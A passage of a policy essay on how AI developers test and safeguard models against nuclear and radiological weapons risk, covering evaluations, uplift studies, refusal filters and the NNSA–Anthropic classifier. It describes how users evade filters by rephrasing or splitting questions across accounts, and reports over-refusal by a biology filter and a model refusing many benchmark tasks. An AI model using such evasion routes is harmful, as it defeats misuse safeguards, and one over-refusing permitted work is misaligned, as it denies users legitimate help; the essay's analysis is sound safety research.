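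OpenAI doesn't say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails. It can hardly be severity, at least for a nuclear explosion. The most likely one is measurability, because OpenAI says in the framework that some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. If so, secrecy helped move nuclear risk off the list of dangers that OpenAI routinely measures, even though secrecy doesn't affect how large the danger is.

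The change affects releases because OpenAI says it won't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold in a tracked category until it has adequate safeguards. Nuclear and radiological risk has a general definition but no High or Critical threshold. The definition covers models that could make a radiological threat possible, or make a nuclear one possible or much quicker to develop, without anyone detecting it. OpenAI plans to respond by strengthening safeguards and consulting the US government, given the difficulty of handling classified information.

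Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, criticized other parts of the new framework but accepted the removal of nuclear risk from the tracked list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argues that biology is by far the biggest of the four threats and that a company has to set priorities. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) is harsher, and argues that the framework requests tests for only a small minority of AI risks and doesn't strictly require any. If that is right, moving nuclear risk back to the tracked list would make tests more likely but wouldn't guarantee them.

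### OpenAI's reasons in 2026

OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework on 28 May to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The document gives a clearer reason than the 2025 framework did. OpenAI says that much of the knowledge needed to make a working nuclear weapon is classified, and that a builder would also need nuclear material and special equipment. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". OpenAI says it will keep researching the threat and discussing with national security officials how to assess it.

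The governance framework includes nuclear and radiological weapons in one of its main risk categories, alongside chemical and biological ones. It sorts models into three tiers by how much they help. The first tier, for minor help, could apply to any of these weapons. The second is for models that help novices create "known biological or chemical threats", and the third describes only biological examples or new threats comparable to dangerous germs. So a model that gives serious help with a nuclear weapon doesn't clearly fit any tier.

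OpenAI is more cautious when it can't rule out a danger in biology. The governance framework says the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't show otherwise. OpenAI hasn't taken a similar precaution for nuclear risk, which it can't fully study, partly because there is no nuclear threshold.

The need for nuclear material is a reasonable defense of this difference, since a novice with a good biology tutor might need only a modest laboratory. The deep research card makes the same argument, but the tight controls it cites, on fissile material and the equipment for producing it, do little to prevent radiological devices.

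OpenAI's later system cards follow the 2025 framework. The first to do so, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, describes tests in the three tracked categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, assesses dangerous capabilities in the same three categories and includes no nuclear or radiological test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, lists the same three. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High or Critical in all of them.

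The same priorities affect how OpenAI monitors its users. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the first stage of the company's misuse monitor checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes those that do to a second model for review. This system isn't designed to find nuclear questions, though OpenAI may catch them in other ways, such as through its general rules on violence.

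OpenAI may still run nuclear tests privately, or government specialists may test its models. In 2025, OpenAI promised to share summaries of its findings in the research categories where feasible, but the GPT-6 Astra card's assessment of dangerous capabilities includes no summary for nuclear risk. The o1 and deep research scores are old, and OpenAI has far surpassed the models tested.

### Amazon's tests under the CBRN label

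Amazon, which develops the Nova models, groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading, "CBRN", which can mislead readers about what its automated tests cover. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) both use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions. WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but has no nuclear part. Amazon used 1,273 of its biology questions and 408 of its chemistry questions.

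The 2025 report mentions radiochemistry among the subjects of these questions, but the 2026 report doesn't. A few radiochemistry questions would test little that is relevant to nuclear weapons anyway. The other automated tests that Amazon names cover biology, laboratory work and chemical images.

Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71% on the chemistry questions, and Nova Premier scored 66%. A reader who saw only that Amazon had tested Nova for "CBRN" risk might think the results were evidence about all four kinds of weapon.

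### Independent tests of nuclear knowledge

Researchers outside the big AI companies have also written nuclear tests, but for other purposes. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) tests competence in nuclear science and follows NuclearQA, a 2023 set of hand-written questions for language models. Reactor engineers and safeguards inspectors need the same competence, so a better score is mostly good news for them. A better score would be a warning only if the knowledge were also scarce and useful for making a weapon.

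*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the policy advice that AI models give. International relations experts at CSIS and the company Scale AI developed 151 scenarios: 76 on nuclear escalation, and 25 each on arms control, nonproliferation and proliferation. Choices varied by model and subject. In the escalation scenarios, how often a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons depended on which country it was advising and, for some models, on the wording.

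These results matter to governments that use AI for advice, but they don't show whether a model can help someone build a bomb. A model could recommend restraint in every scenario and still contain a great deal of information about weapons.

### How much more companies publish on biology

OpenAI published far more about biology even while it was still testing for nuclear risk. For the o1 system card, 46 biology experts made thousands of comparisons between answers from models and answers from human experts. Six other experts used o1 for a week to answer difficult questions, and all six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. This wasn't a controlled uplift study, but it was closer to one than the nuclear tests were.

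The gap has since grown. The table compares OpenAI's nuclear tests of o1 with its biological tests of GPT-6 Astra.

| | Nuclear and radiological tests of o1, 2024 | Biological tests of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Two question sets and 42 expert conversations | Eight main automated tests, with red-teaming and outside evaluations |
| Human scores for comparison | None published | Published for all four tests of help to novices |
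| Score that would cause concern | None for the question sets | One for each of the eight tests |
| Answers from unpublished experiments | None | Three new tests |

Biology takes up pages 7 to 22 of OpenAI's next major system card, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). One exploratory test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. The model can't have memorized the results because they are unpublished, and OpenAI can grade the estimate without asking the government.

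Companies testing models for nuclear risk have no similar supply of new answers. A virologist can run a harmless experiment and give the results to a company, but government laboratories run the experiments that would reveal most about nuclear weapons, and they keep the results secret. OpenAI's priorities also explain part of the gap. It said in 2025 that it concentrated on biology and chemistry because they had the lowest barriers to entry, so it might have published less on nuclear risk even if all the information had been public.

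Open biological testing also lets an outside group tell a company exactly what went wrong. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. SecureBio had found that one version, with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request in that test, and SecureBio published its account within weeks of the release. NNSA's feedback to Anthropic is too general to guide a fix like this.

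## The Nth Country Experiment and the value of weapons knowledge

If NNSA found that a new model could answer every question on a secret test of nuclear weapons knowledge, how worrying that was would depend on how much the answers would help someone build a bomb. In the 1960s, the US government investigated a similar question by asking a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

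### Three physicists without secrets

The laboratory in Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment from 1964 to 1967. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons when it began, and analysts called whichever came next the "Nth country". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists could do if they were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons and had only unclassified technology.

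The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified US documents, has published the surviving public record of the experiment. Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The participants could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing and other technical work. They had to avoid classified information but needed security clearances because any weapons information they worked out would be born secret.

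The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited their report, said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The physicists could have learned from a supervisor's surprise which of their ideas were right, just as an AI company can confirm a secret from the grade on a test answer.

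Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took three, with the physicists working part-time. In April 1967, they submitted their design to a hypothetical test. The laboratory judged the design credible, but Dobson and Selden didn't learn this until after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

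Nobody built the weapon, so this verdict rests on expert judgment, and the detailed reasons for it are still classified. The physicists didn't have to obtain nuclear material or manufacture any parts. They assumed that their imaginary country had the laboratories, factories and staff to do both.

The three physicists were also unusually able. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They had Livermore's computers and a library of unclassified reports, and unlike the Manhattan Project scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

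Livermore showed that a good team could do without secrets, but the experiment had no comparison group, so it could not measure the secrets' worth in time saved. A second team with access to them might have finished in three months or in two and a half years.

### The argument that AI adds little

A skeptic can use this history to argue that even a perfect test score would mean little:

1. The basic science is old and public, so a model can say little that a determined reader couldn't find.
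2. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and they acquired them without chatbots.
3. Nuclear material and engineering are the real barriers, and a model supplies neither.

An AI model therefore adds little to the danger, on this view, however much it knows.

The claim about material has the most support. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear facilities may be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, reach a similar conclusion about material.

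Both findings came out of the same series of workshops, so they are not independent. The Forum funded those workshops, and it represents AI companies, which would benefit if nuclear operators did most of the work. But the National Academies, which had no such interest, also treated material as the main obstacle for terrorists.

Even so, the conclusion follows only if AI is also useless for getting material. The Forum worries most that AI could be an "accelerant" for theft or sabotage, because it can combine scattered public information about nuclear sites. Some experts at the workshops were less convinced, pointing out that the latest models are not the only tools that can search large amounts of data quickly.

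The science is indeed old, but the Nth Country Experiment makes that less reassuring. The literature was already sufficient in the 1960s, yet excellent physicists took years to use it. They had to decide what to read, what to believe and how to fit it together. Energy Department reviewers seem to think this selection is still valuable. When they declassified parts of the Livermore report, they withheld the entire list of published sources, even though every item on it was unclassified.

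A model that could do the selecting would provide something a library doesn't. But it might not provide what scholars call tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn only from practice and from working with experienced colleagues. Frank argued similarly in the 1960s that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

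Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI can get around part of this obstacle. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* compares a model to technical support that stays with an ordinary person for weeks and helps whenever something goes wrong. The comparison is mainly about biology, where a novice might have an experiment to troubleshoot. Someone trying to build a nuclear weapon without nuclear material would never reach that stage.

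The nine nuclear states succeeded without AI, which shows that it isn't necessary, but it might still make a program faster, cheaper or easier to hide. Counting only successes also leaves out the programs that failed or were discovered in time, some of which may have lacked the expertise that a model could offer.

The US government evidently expects AI to be useful to a country that already has nuclear material, experts and decades of test data. Scientific American reports that President Trump's Genesis Mission will use AI to help maintain and modernize the American arsenal.

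### Khlaaf's criticisms and Anthropic's case for acting early

Heidy Khlaaf's skepticism is about training data rather than nuclear material. She objects that Anthropic's classifier is pointless if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. This assumes that a dangerous nuclear ability could not be "emergent", meaning a by-product of a model's general training.

Khlaaf had made the broader argument a year earlier in *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024). The paper calls it an "unproven hypothesis" that more computing power brings unforeseen new abilities, and says that neural networks can't solve tasks outside the data they were trained on. It also argues that hypothetical weapons of mass destruction have distracted policymakers from AI that armies already use for surveillance and targeting.

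The strict form of the claim about training data, that a model can only repeat what it has read, is no longer safe to assume. By late 2026, AI systems were proving mathematical results that no person had proved before. That doesn't establish that they can design weapons, because a computer can check a proof, while checking a weapon design takes secret data or experiments.

The Nth Country Experiment also counts against Khlaaf's position, because Dobson and Selden had no nuclear secrets either. Khlaaf would need to show that a model can't do what good physicists did with the same literature. That assumption was reasonable in 2024 but is less reasonable now.

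Khlaaf also criticizes the government for sharing sensitive nuclear data with AI companies. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that this creates a proliferation risk of its own, because the companies lack the expertise to recognize nuclear secrets or manage their misuse, and attackers may be able to extract what a model learned in training. The paper's examples are AI tools for drafting reactor license applications and OpenAI's work with the national laboratories on nuclear weapons security, not NNSA's tests of Claude.

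The two criticisms are related, because if dangerous ability comes from data, training a model on secrets is the surest way to make it dangerous. This worry applies less to the tests of Claude, since nothing public suggests that Anthropic received Restricted Data. But the obvious way to fix NNSA's vague feedback is to tell the company more, which would increase the access that Guerra and Khlaaf object to.

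In August 2025, before Gault's article appeared, Anthropic wrote that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. This case for safeguards doesn't depend on Claude already having that knowledge. A company that waited for proof of danger might also have a dangerous model in public use for a year, which is how long NNSA spent red-teaming Claude before it and Anthropic began building safeguards.

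But the same reasoning would justify a safeguard against almost any danger that nobody can rule out, so it needs some estimate of how likely the danger is and what the safeguard costs. Anthropic has offered both for biological weapons. Amodei writes that the company added classifiers to block help with them when its tests showed Claude getting close to a danger threshold, and that in some models the classifiers account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Anthropic has published no comparable test result for nuclear weapons. Its case for nuclear monitoring is that it should be prepared, which is a reasonable argument if the monitoring is cheap and rarely disturbs legitimate users.

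### Who would gain from a capable model

Amodei writes that a disturbed loner "probably can't build a nuclear weapon". People with the skill to kill on a huge scale are usually educated and stable, with a lot to lose, and few of them want to do it. Amodei fears that AI could give that skill to people who do. He worries most about biology but extends the argument to nuclear technology, where it is weaker because such people would still lack the nuclear material.

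Amazon has tested a similar case. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which non-experts were recruited to write attack plans for fictional characters. The nuclear part had 135 participants, none of whom had completed more than two courses in nuclear science. One group used only an internet search engine, and another had an unreleased frontier model from the start. A third group wrote plans with the search engine and then revised them with the model.

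Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and equaled at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans written with the model from scratch and for revised ones. No nuclear measure met this standard. Yet the graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 26% of the nuclear cases.

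This is useful evidence about uplift but not about weapons knowledge, because the nuclear scenario involved smuggling nuclear material, not designing or building a device. The model didn't measurably help novices overcome the material barrier, though a rule this strict, with groups of about 45 people, could miss a smaller real gain. The researchers did find material uplift in their radiological scenario before Amazon added safeguards. The skeptical argument is weaker there anyway, because radioactive sources are much easier to obtain.

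An organized group could have money, patience and some trained members. Case Lackner and Kara think that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that such a group might be able to build a crude device from already public information. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Selden similarly said that a terrorist group could do it if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. AI might make up for a shortage of technical skill, but only in a group that had everything else it needed.

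Such a group must both get enough material and make a device that works, so its overall chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material and, if it does, a 20% chance of making a working device. Its overall chance is 1 in 5,000. If AI raises the 20% to 60%, the overall chance triples to 3 in 5,000. The scarcity of material therefore doesn't make the effect of knowledge negligible, though the skeptic is right that the risk is still small and that guarding the material better would reduce it whether or not a group uses AI.

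The skeptic's argument is weakest for states, because some can produce their own material. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that language models may soon replace some of the scarce specialists a government needs to design a bomb and conceal the work. Inspectors focus on the production of nuclear material, which is hard to hide, but the final work of turning that material into a weapon is much harder to detect.

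Allison and Herzog describe the contest with a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection at time t, and D is everyone else's ability to detect it. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index, P minus D, starts at −30. A negative number means that detection is ahead. In the model, P rises along an S-shaped curve as commercial AI improves, while D jumps occasionally, usually after a crisis. If P reached 45 before D moved, the gap would shrink to 5 points, and a government that had been afraid of getting caught might then decide to risk it.

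Allison and Herzog acknowledge that the index's starting numbers are assumptions, and they offer it as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. It doesn't measure how much AI would help. They also cite a more optimistic argument, that states often struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programs, but reply that commercial AI is so common that most governments will already have people who can use it. This reply addresses the worry about adoption better than the one about engineering, since someone skilled at using a chatbot may never have run a nuclear plant. AI also helps inspectors, and the Genesis Mission includes plans to search satellite images and other data for signs of illicit nuclear material.

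A safeguard on Claude would do little to stop a determined government, which could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What AI agents change

Much of this argument dates from a time when people mainly asked chatbots questions. By 2026, people could also give a long technical task to an AI agent, a system that plans the work, writes and runs software, checks the results and tries again. Gupta and colleagues tested people in conversation with a model, so their nuclear result is little evidence of what someone could do with a team of agents.

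AI agents are the strongest challenge to the claim that old science is harmless. Dobson and Selden spent their years at Livermore reading, calculating and revising, all of which agents do. If agents can compress that work into weeks, or let an average graduate do it, the time and talent the experiment required become much less of a barrier.

AI models help less with obtaining material and practical skill. Case Lackner and Kara note that AI could help with cyberattacks on nuclear sites by writing code, but they think an attacker would probably still need physical access to the most dangerous sites.

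Weapon designers also need to know whether their design is right. Dobson and Selden had to wait for Frank to tell them. A terrorist group with a confident answer from an agent would have nobody to ask, and might spend years and all its material on a mistake. A government could hire experts and run experiments, so it would have a better chance of catching the agent's errors.

NNSA could repeat the Nth Country Experiment with AI agents in place of physicists, giving them only public sources and having weapons designers judge the result. This would be a far better test than a list of questions, and adding a second team with ordinary software would provide the comparison Livermore lacked. However, a successful design would be classified from the moment it was created, so the public might not learn much. When Frank introduced the briefings on the original experiment, the only unclassified facts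 about it were that the physicists had used no secret sources and that they had succeeded.

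## Telling weapons questions from civilian nuclear questions

The physicists at Livermore worked from the same open literature that reactor engineers, radiation doctors and arms control researchers read. An AI company that wants to refuse a weapons program but still help those people has to tell their questions from a weapons builder's, and the physics involved does little to distinguish them. The same properties of uranium and plutonium govern a reactor, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction steady, and a bomb, which lets one grow extremely fast. An enrichment plant can make power station fuel, which usually contains less than 5% uranium-235. With more work, it can make highly enriched uranium, which by international convention contains at least 20%.

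The vocabulary overlaps too. Nuclear inspectors use "safeguards" to mean the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that countries aren't diverting civilian material to weapons, while AI companies use it to mean the filters on their chatbots. Inspectors have to know what diversion looks like, so their questions can resemble a proliferator's. Journalists can also confuse civilian questions with weapons questions. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave conversations about building reactors as an example of what Anthropic's nuclear classifier would block, although Anthropic had counted discussions of nuclear energy as benign.

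### The lines in existing law

Restricted Data doesn't neatly separate weapons questions from civilian ones, because its legal definition covers the use of nuclear material to produce energy as well as the design of weapons. The government has declassified most of what civilian reactor engineers need. The information that remains secret is mostly about weapons, the production of their materials and naval reactors, and companies aren't allowed to see it.

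The Energy Department also controls some information that isn't secret. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information is government information about the design and security of nuclear defense facilities, or about weapon designs that used to be Restricted Data. Information qualifies only if its release could reasonably be expected to make illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely. That test is close to what an AI company wants to know, because it is about the consequences of disclosure. But the test doesn't apply to information that is already widely public, which is most of what a chatbot learns from.

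The export rule most relevant to a chatbot's work is Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which NNSA administers. It governs the technology and assistance that Americans give to foreign nuclear programs, and it can apply to a conversation with a foreign colleague in an American office. The department gives blanket permission for most help with civilian power reactors in a list of countries. Technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used fuel needs specific permission regardless of the country. Public information and the results of fundamental research are exempt.

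Reactor advice that is legal to give an engineer in France can therefore require a license when given to an engineer from another country. A chatbot usually can't verify its user's nationality, though much of what it writes would probably be exempt as public information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Commerce Department have their own export rules, mainly for nuclear material, equipment and goods that also have ordinary uses.

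All of these rules restrict people who hold information or goods. Someone who asks a question usually doesn't disclose or transfer anything, so the law doesn't classify questions as suspicious. A company that obeyed every rule would still have to decide which questions to answer.

### What a safeguard can judge

A safeguard can check the subject of a conversation, the level of detail in the answer, the user's apparent purpose, or how the questions develop over the whole conversation.

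A question's subject is the easiest feature to judge and the least useful. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits developing "weapons-critical technology" and gives enrichment as an example. The phrase appears in a ban on nuclear and other weapons, so it presumably refers to weapons work, and the policy states that it doesn't categorically prohibit use by any industry. But a company that makes reactor fuel also develops enrichment technology, and a filter based only on subject would treat it like a weapons program.

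The level of detail in an answer is a more promising place to draw the line than the intent behind a question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that training a model to refuse based on the intent in a prompt makes its behavior brittle, because it will fully answer a harmful question in innocent words and may refuse a legitimate user. The paper proposes training the model on the safety of its output instead, so that it can explain a sensitive subject in general terms and leave out the dangerous specifics. OpenAI found that this improved safety on dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, while safety on openly malicious questions stayed about the same.

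The paper's case study is biology, where instructions become more dangerous as they become more detailed and usable. That link is weaker in nuclear work. A plant operator may need a page of exact figures that would help nobody build a weapon, while a secret about weapon design might fit in one sentence.

A user's purpose matters most morally, but users can lie about it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an account of the filters on one of the company's most capable public models, warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Honest work can also look suspicious. When Jensen and colleagues tested models' policy advice, they ran the same nuclear scenarios repeatedly, and in some prompts they added sentences urging a nuclear strike. A filter with access only to the text might classify this as an obsessive user planning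 a war.

Researchers sometimes judge the risk of their own work by its intended purpose. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), which offers shared datasets for testing models of fission and fusion systems, describes the data as benign because the reactor concepts are "specifically designed for energy production only". The data may well be benign, but this reason is weak because a design's purpose doesn't determine what else someone could learn from it.

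The pattern of a conversation is the hardest of the four to fake. Someone with a weapons project eventually has to ask how the parts fit together, even if each question sounds like homework. To judge the pattern, the company has to keep and analyze more of what its users write, and a user can hide it by spreading questions over several accounts. A nuclear engineering student might also cover fission, enrichment and the effects of weapons in one semester, in much the same order as a would-be proliferator.

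### Six hard cases

**Reactor coursework** is the easiest of the six because the government publishes so much of it. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests AI models on the exam for people who run American reactors. Its references include question banks that the NRC has put online and the Energy Department's two-volume handbook on reactor theory. A model that explains this material reveals only what the government has chosen to teach. A company could treat anything in such publications as safe to explain, and look more closely only when a student's questions go beyond them.

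**Medical isotope production** shares both physics and materials with weapons work. Reactors make many of the radioactive isotopes that doctors use to find and treat disease, and producers have traditionally made one of the most common by irradiating uranium, in some cases highly enriched uranium. Part 810 exempts the production of isotopes for medicines as long as the process doesn't involve special nuclear material. An AI safeguard could draw a similar line and apply more scrutiny when a conversation moves from the medicine to the uranium.

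Isotope researchers also want a model to find scattered facts and put them together, the same skill that worried Judge Warren in the *Progressive* case. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in May 2025, where 14 teams tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models on fission and fusion problems. The isotope team found that AI could combine dispersed sources to work out correctly what the laboratory's own reactor can produce.

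Criticality safety is probably the hardest case. Its specialists make sure that nuclear material in a factory, laboratory or waste store can't start a chain reaction by accident, so they need precise answers about the conditions that would start one. Someone who wants to cause a chain reaction could ask equally detailed questions on the same subject, and a chatbot can't verify why a user is asking. Refusing to answer specialists would also make accidents harder to prevent.

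Until recently, the models were too weak for this problem to show. At Oak Ridge, the teams that used restricted simulation programs such as SCALE and MCNP couldn't get working input files from the models "despite extensive prompting". Specialists use both programs for criticality safety, among other things. AI models have since become far better at writing technical software, so companies can't rely on such failures as a safeguard.

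Questions about **enrichment policy** look more dangerous than they are. An analyst who asks why a treaty caps enrichment at a certain percentage needs numbers about politics and time, not about how to build enrichment machines. Level of detail is a good test here, provided the safeguard considers the kind of detail in the answer rather than the amount. The test works less well for an engineer at a commercial enrichment plant, whose work is lawful but requires the technical detail the analyst doesn't need.

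Any test based on subject would flag questions about **weapons history**, even though any public library can answer most questions about the Manhattan Project. But a historian of technology wants to know why the designers chose one approach over another, and may have to piece together many small facts to explain it. A safeguard based only on purpose would have let Howard Morland through, because he was a writer with no weapons project, yet a judge found that his article contained vital secrets.

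News of a war over a nuclear program makes many people curious about the same sites and materials in the same week. Anthropic found that its classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, and that reviewing several flagged conversations together cleared them. A reviewer can infer little from one person's sudden interest in an enrichment site, but when thousands of people become interested the morning after an airstrike, they are likely reacting to the news.

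### What each kind of error costs

If a safeguard misses a dangerous conversation, the worst outcome is a nuclear explosion, though one answer is unlikely to decide whether a weapons project succeeds. If it stops a legitimate conversation, someone loses half an hour or gives up on useful work. This difference in severity doesn't by itself mean that a company should block anything doubtful.

Suppose that each wrongful refusal wastes $20 of somebody's time and that a nuclear attack would cost $1 trillion. If one blocked conversation in 10,000 belongs to a real weapons project, the filter costs about $200,000 in wasted time for each project it interrupts. It is worth having if the interruption lowers the project's chance of success by at least 1 in 5 million. If the share is instead one in a billion, the filter costs $20 billion per project, and the interruption would have to lower the chance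 of success by at least 1 in 50. All these numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies and the government can supply the most important one, which is the share of blocked conversations that belong to real weapons projects.

The sum also leaves out some drawbacks of refusing. A refusal does little good if the answer is in a textbook, and it may do harm if it sends a suspicious user to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A broad filter would also block some people who are working against proliferation. Herzog, Berke and colleagues write in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (2026) that AI may improve the monitoring and verification of nuclear activities. One of the principles they publish from an April 2026 conference of more than 100 experts is that AI could help detect the diversion of civilian programs to weapons. Analysts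 can't use a model for this if it won't discuss the signs of diversion.

### Evidence of refusals

Little public evidence shows that AI models often refuse civilian nuclear questions. Almeldein and colleagues' summary of the problems the Oak Ridge teams had includes paywalled papers, missing data, wrong values and bad citations, but not refusals. The teams were mostly energy researchers at a national laboratory who used the models for one day, so the workshop is weak evidence of what a student would experience or how later models with stricter filters behave. The false alarms over Middle East news are the clearest documented nuclear mistakes, but Anthropic describes them as wrong labels and doesn't say that Claude refused to answer.

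Over-refusal can be severe, as it was in biology. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August, it rewrote the rules used to train the filter, describing benign uses in more detail, and reported about 85% fewer switches to the less capable model in its tests. Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

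*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects. Fable 5 flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and the work switched to another model partway through. Some nuclear questions may well be flagged too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology, hacking, copying the model and some AI development as reasons for a switch, but has no nuclear category. Still, a chemist working on a radioactive drug could trigger the filter for drug design. The checks also cover files and search results, so an arms control researcher could trigger one with a document rather than a question.

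The small number of documented refusals to answer nuclear questions is only weak evidence that such refusals are rare. Few people publish an account of a chatbot refusing to answer them, and the Frontier Model Forum says it will release material from its nuclear work only after careful expert review, to avoid spreading dangerous information or drawing attention to it.

### Blocking, monitoring and verified access

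Blocking is the only one of the three that keeps the answer from the user, so it suits the narrow set of questions where a single answer could do real damage. But users can see each refusal and rephrase the question until it gets through. On Fable 5, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, which makes repeated attempts a little more expensive, though honest users who are blocked pay too. Sending the question to a weaker model, or giving a general answer without the specifics, reduces the harm of a mistaken block.

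With monitoring, the user gets an answer and a classifier passes worrying conversations on for review. A student whom it wrongly flags may never notice, so the mistake does less harm, though the student loses some privacy. The user will already have any dangerous answer by the time someone reviews the conversation. That matters less for nuclear weapons than for most other threats, because anyone without nuclear material is still far from having a weapon, and a warning a week later may leave time to investigate. Monitoring seems the better choice for most nuclear conversations as long as material stays hard to get and somebody reads the warnings.

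Verified access lets people with a professional need use a model with fewer restrictions. It would help criticality safety specialists most, because no one can confirm the purpose of their questions from the text alone. Anthropic already combines the three approaches in its stricter protections. One set of classifiers blocks answers as the model writes them, more powerful classifiers check for attempts to get around the blocks, and some users are exempt from the blocking.

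OpenAI and Anthropic both have such programs for biology. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI admits that its usual safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service after reviewing their safety and security controls. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organizations to describe themselves and what they plan to do. Anthropic has one program for life sciences and another for cybersecurity, and offers both for its newest model, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Neither company's pages on these programs mention a nuclear equivalent. If the models rarely refuse nuclear questions, there may be little demand for one.

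The nuclear profession is small and heavily licensed, so a reactor operator or fuel company could prove its identity to a vetting program more easily than most biologists could. Students, journalists and historians, who account for several of the hard cases, would have fewer credentials to show. An AI company would also have to check Part 810 before giving a foreign engineer detailed help, and its vetting would not entitle anyone to Restricted Data.

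Credentials don't guarantee good intentions. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. He would probably have passed a check on professional standing. A company that gives nuclear specialists more access would still need to monitor how they use it.

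## The nuclear classifier built by NNSA and Anthropic

On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with NNSA and the national laboratories, that identifies conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose to monitor nuclear conversations rather than rely on blocking them. The classifier is the most concrete public result of NNSA's work on Claude. Nearly all the evidence about how well it works comes from Anthropic.

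### How the two sides built it

After a year of red-teaming Claude, NNSA's staff knew a lot about what a worrying conversation looks like, but they couldn't tell Anthropic everything they knew. Anthropic couldn't freely show a national security agency what its users write. Anthropic describes working around these two limits as harder than the technical work, which went in five steps:

1. NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, meant to separate conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
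2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign.
4. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that they matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic revised its approach in response to NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

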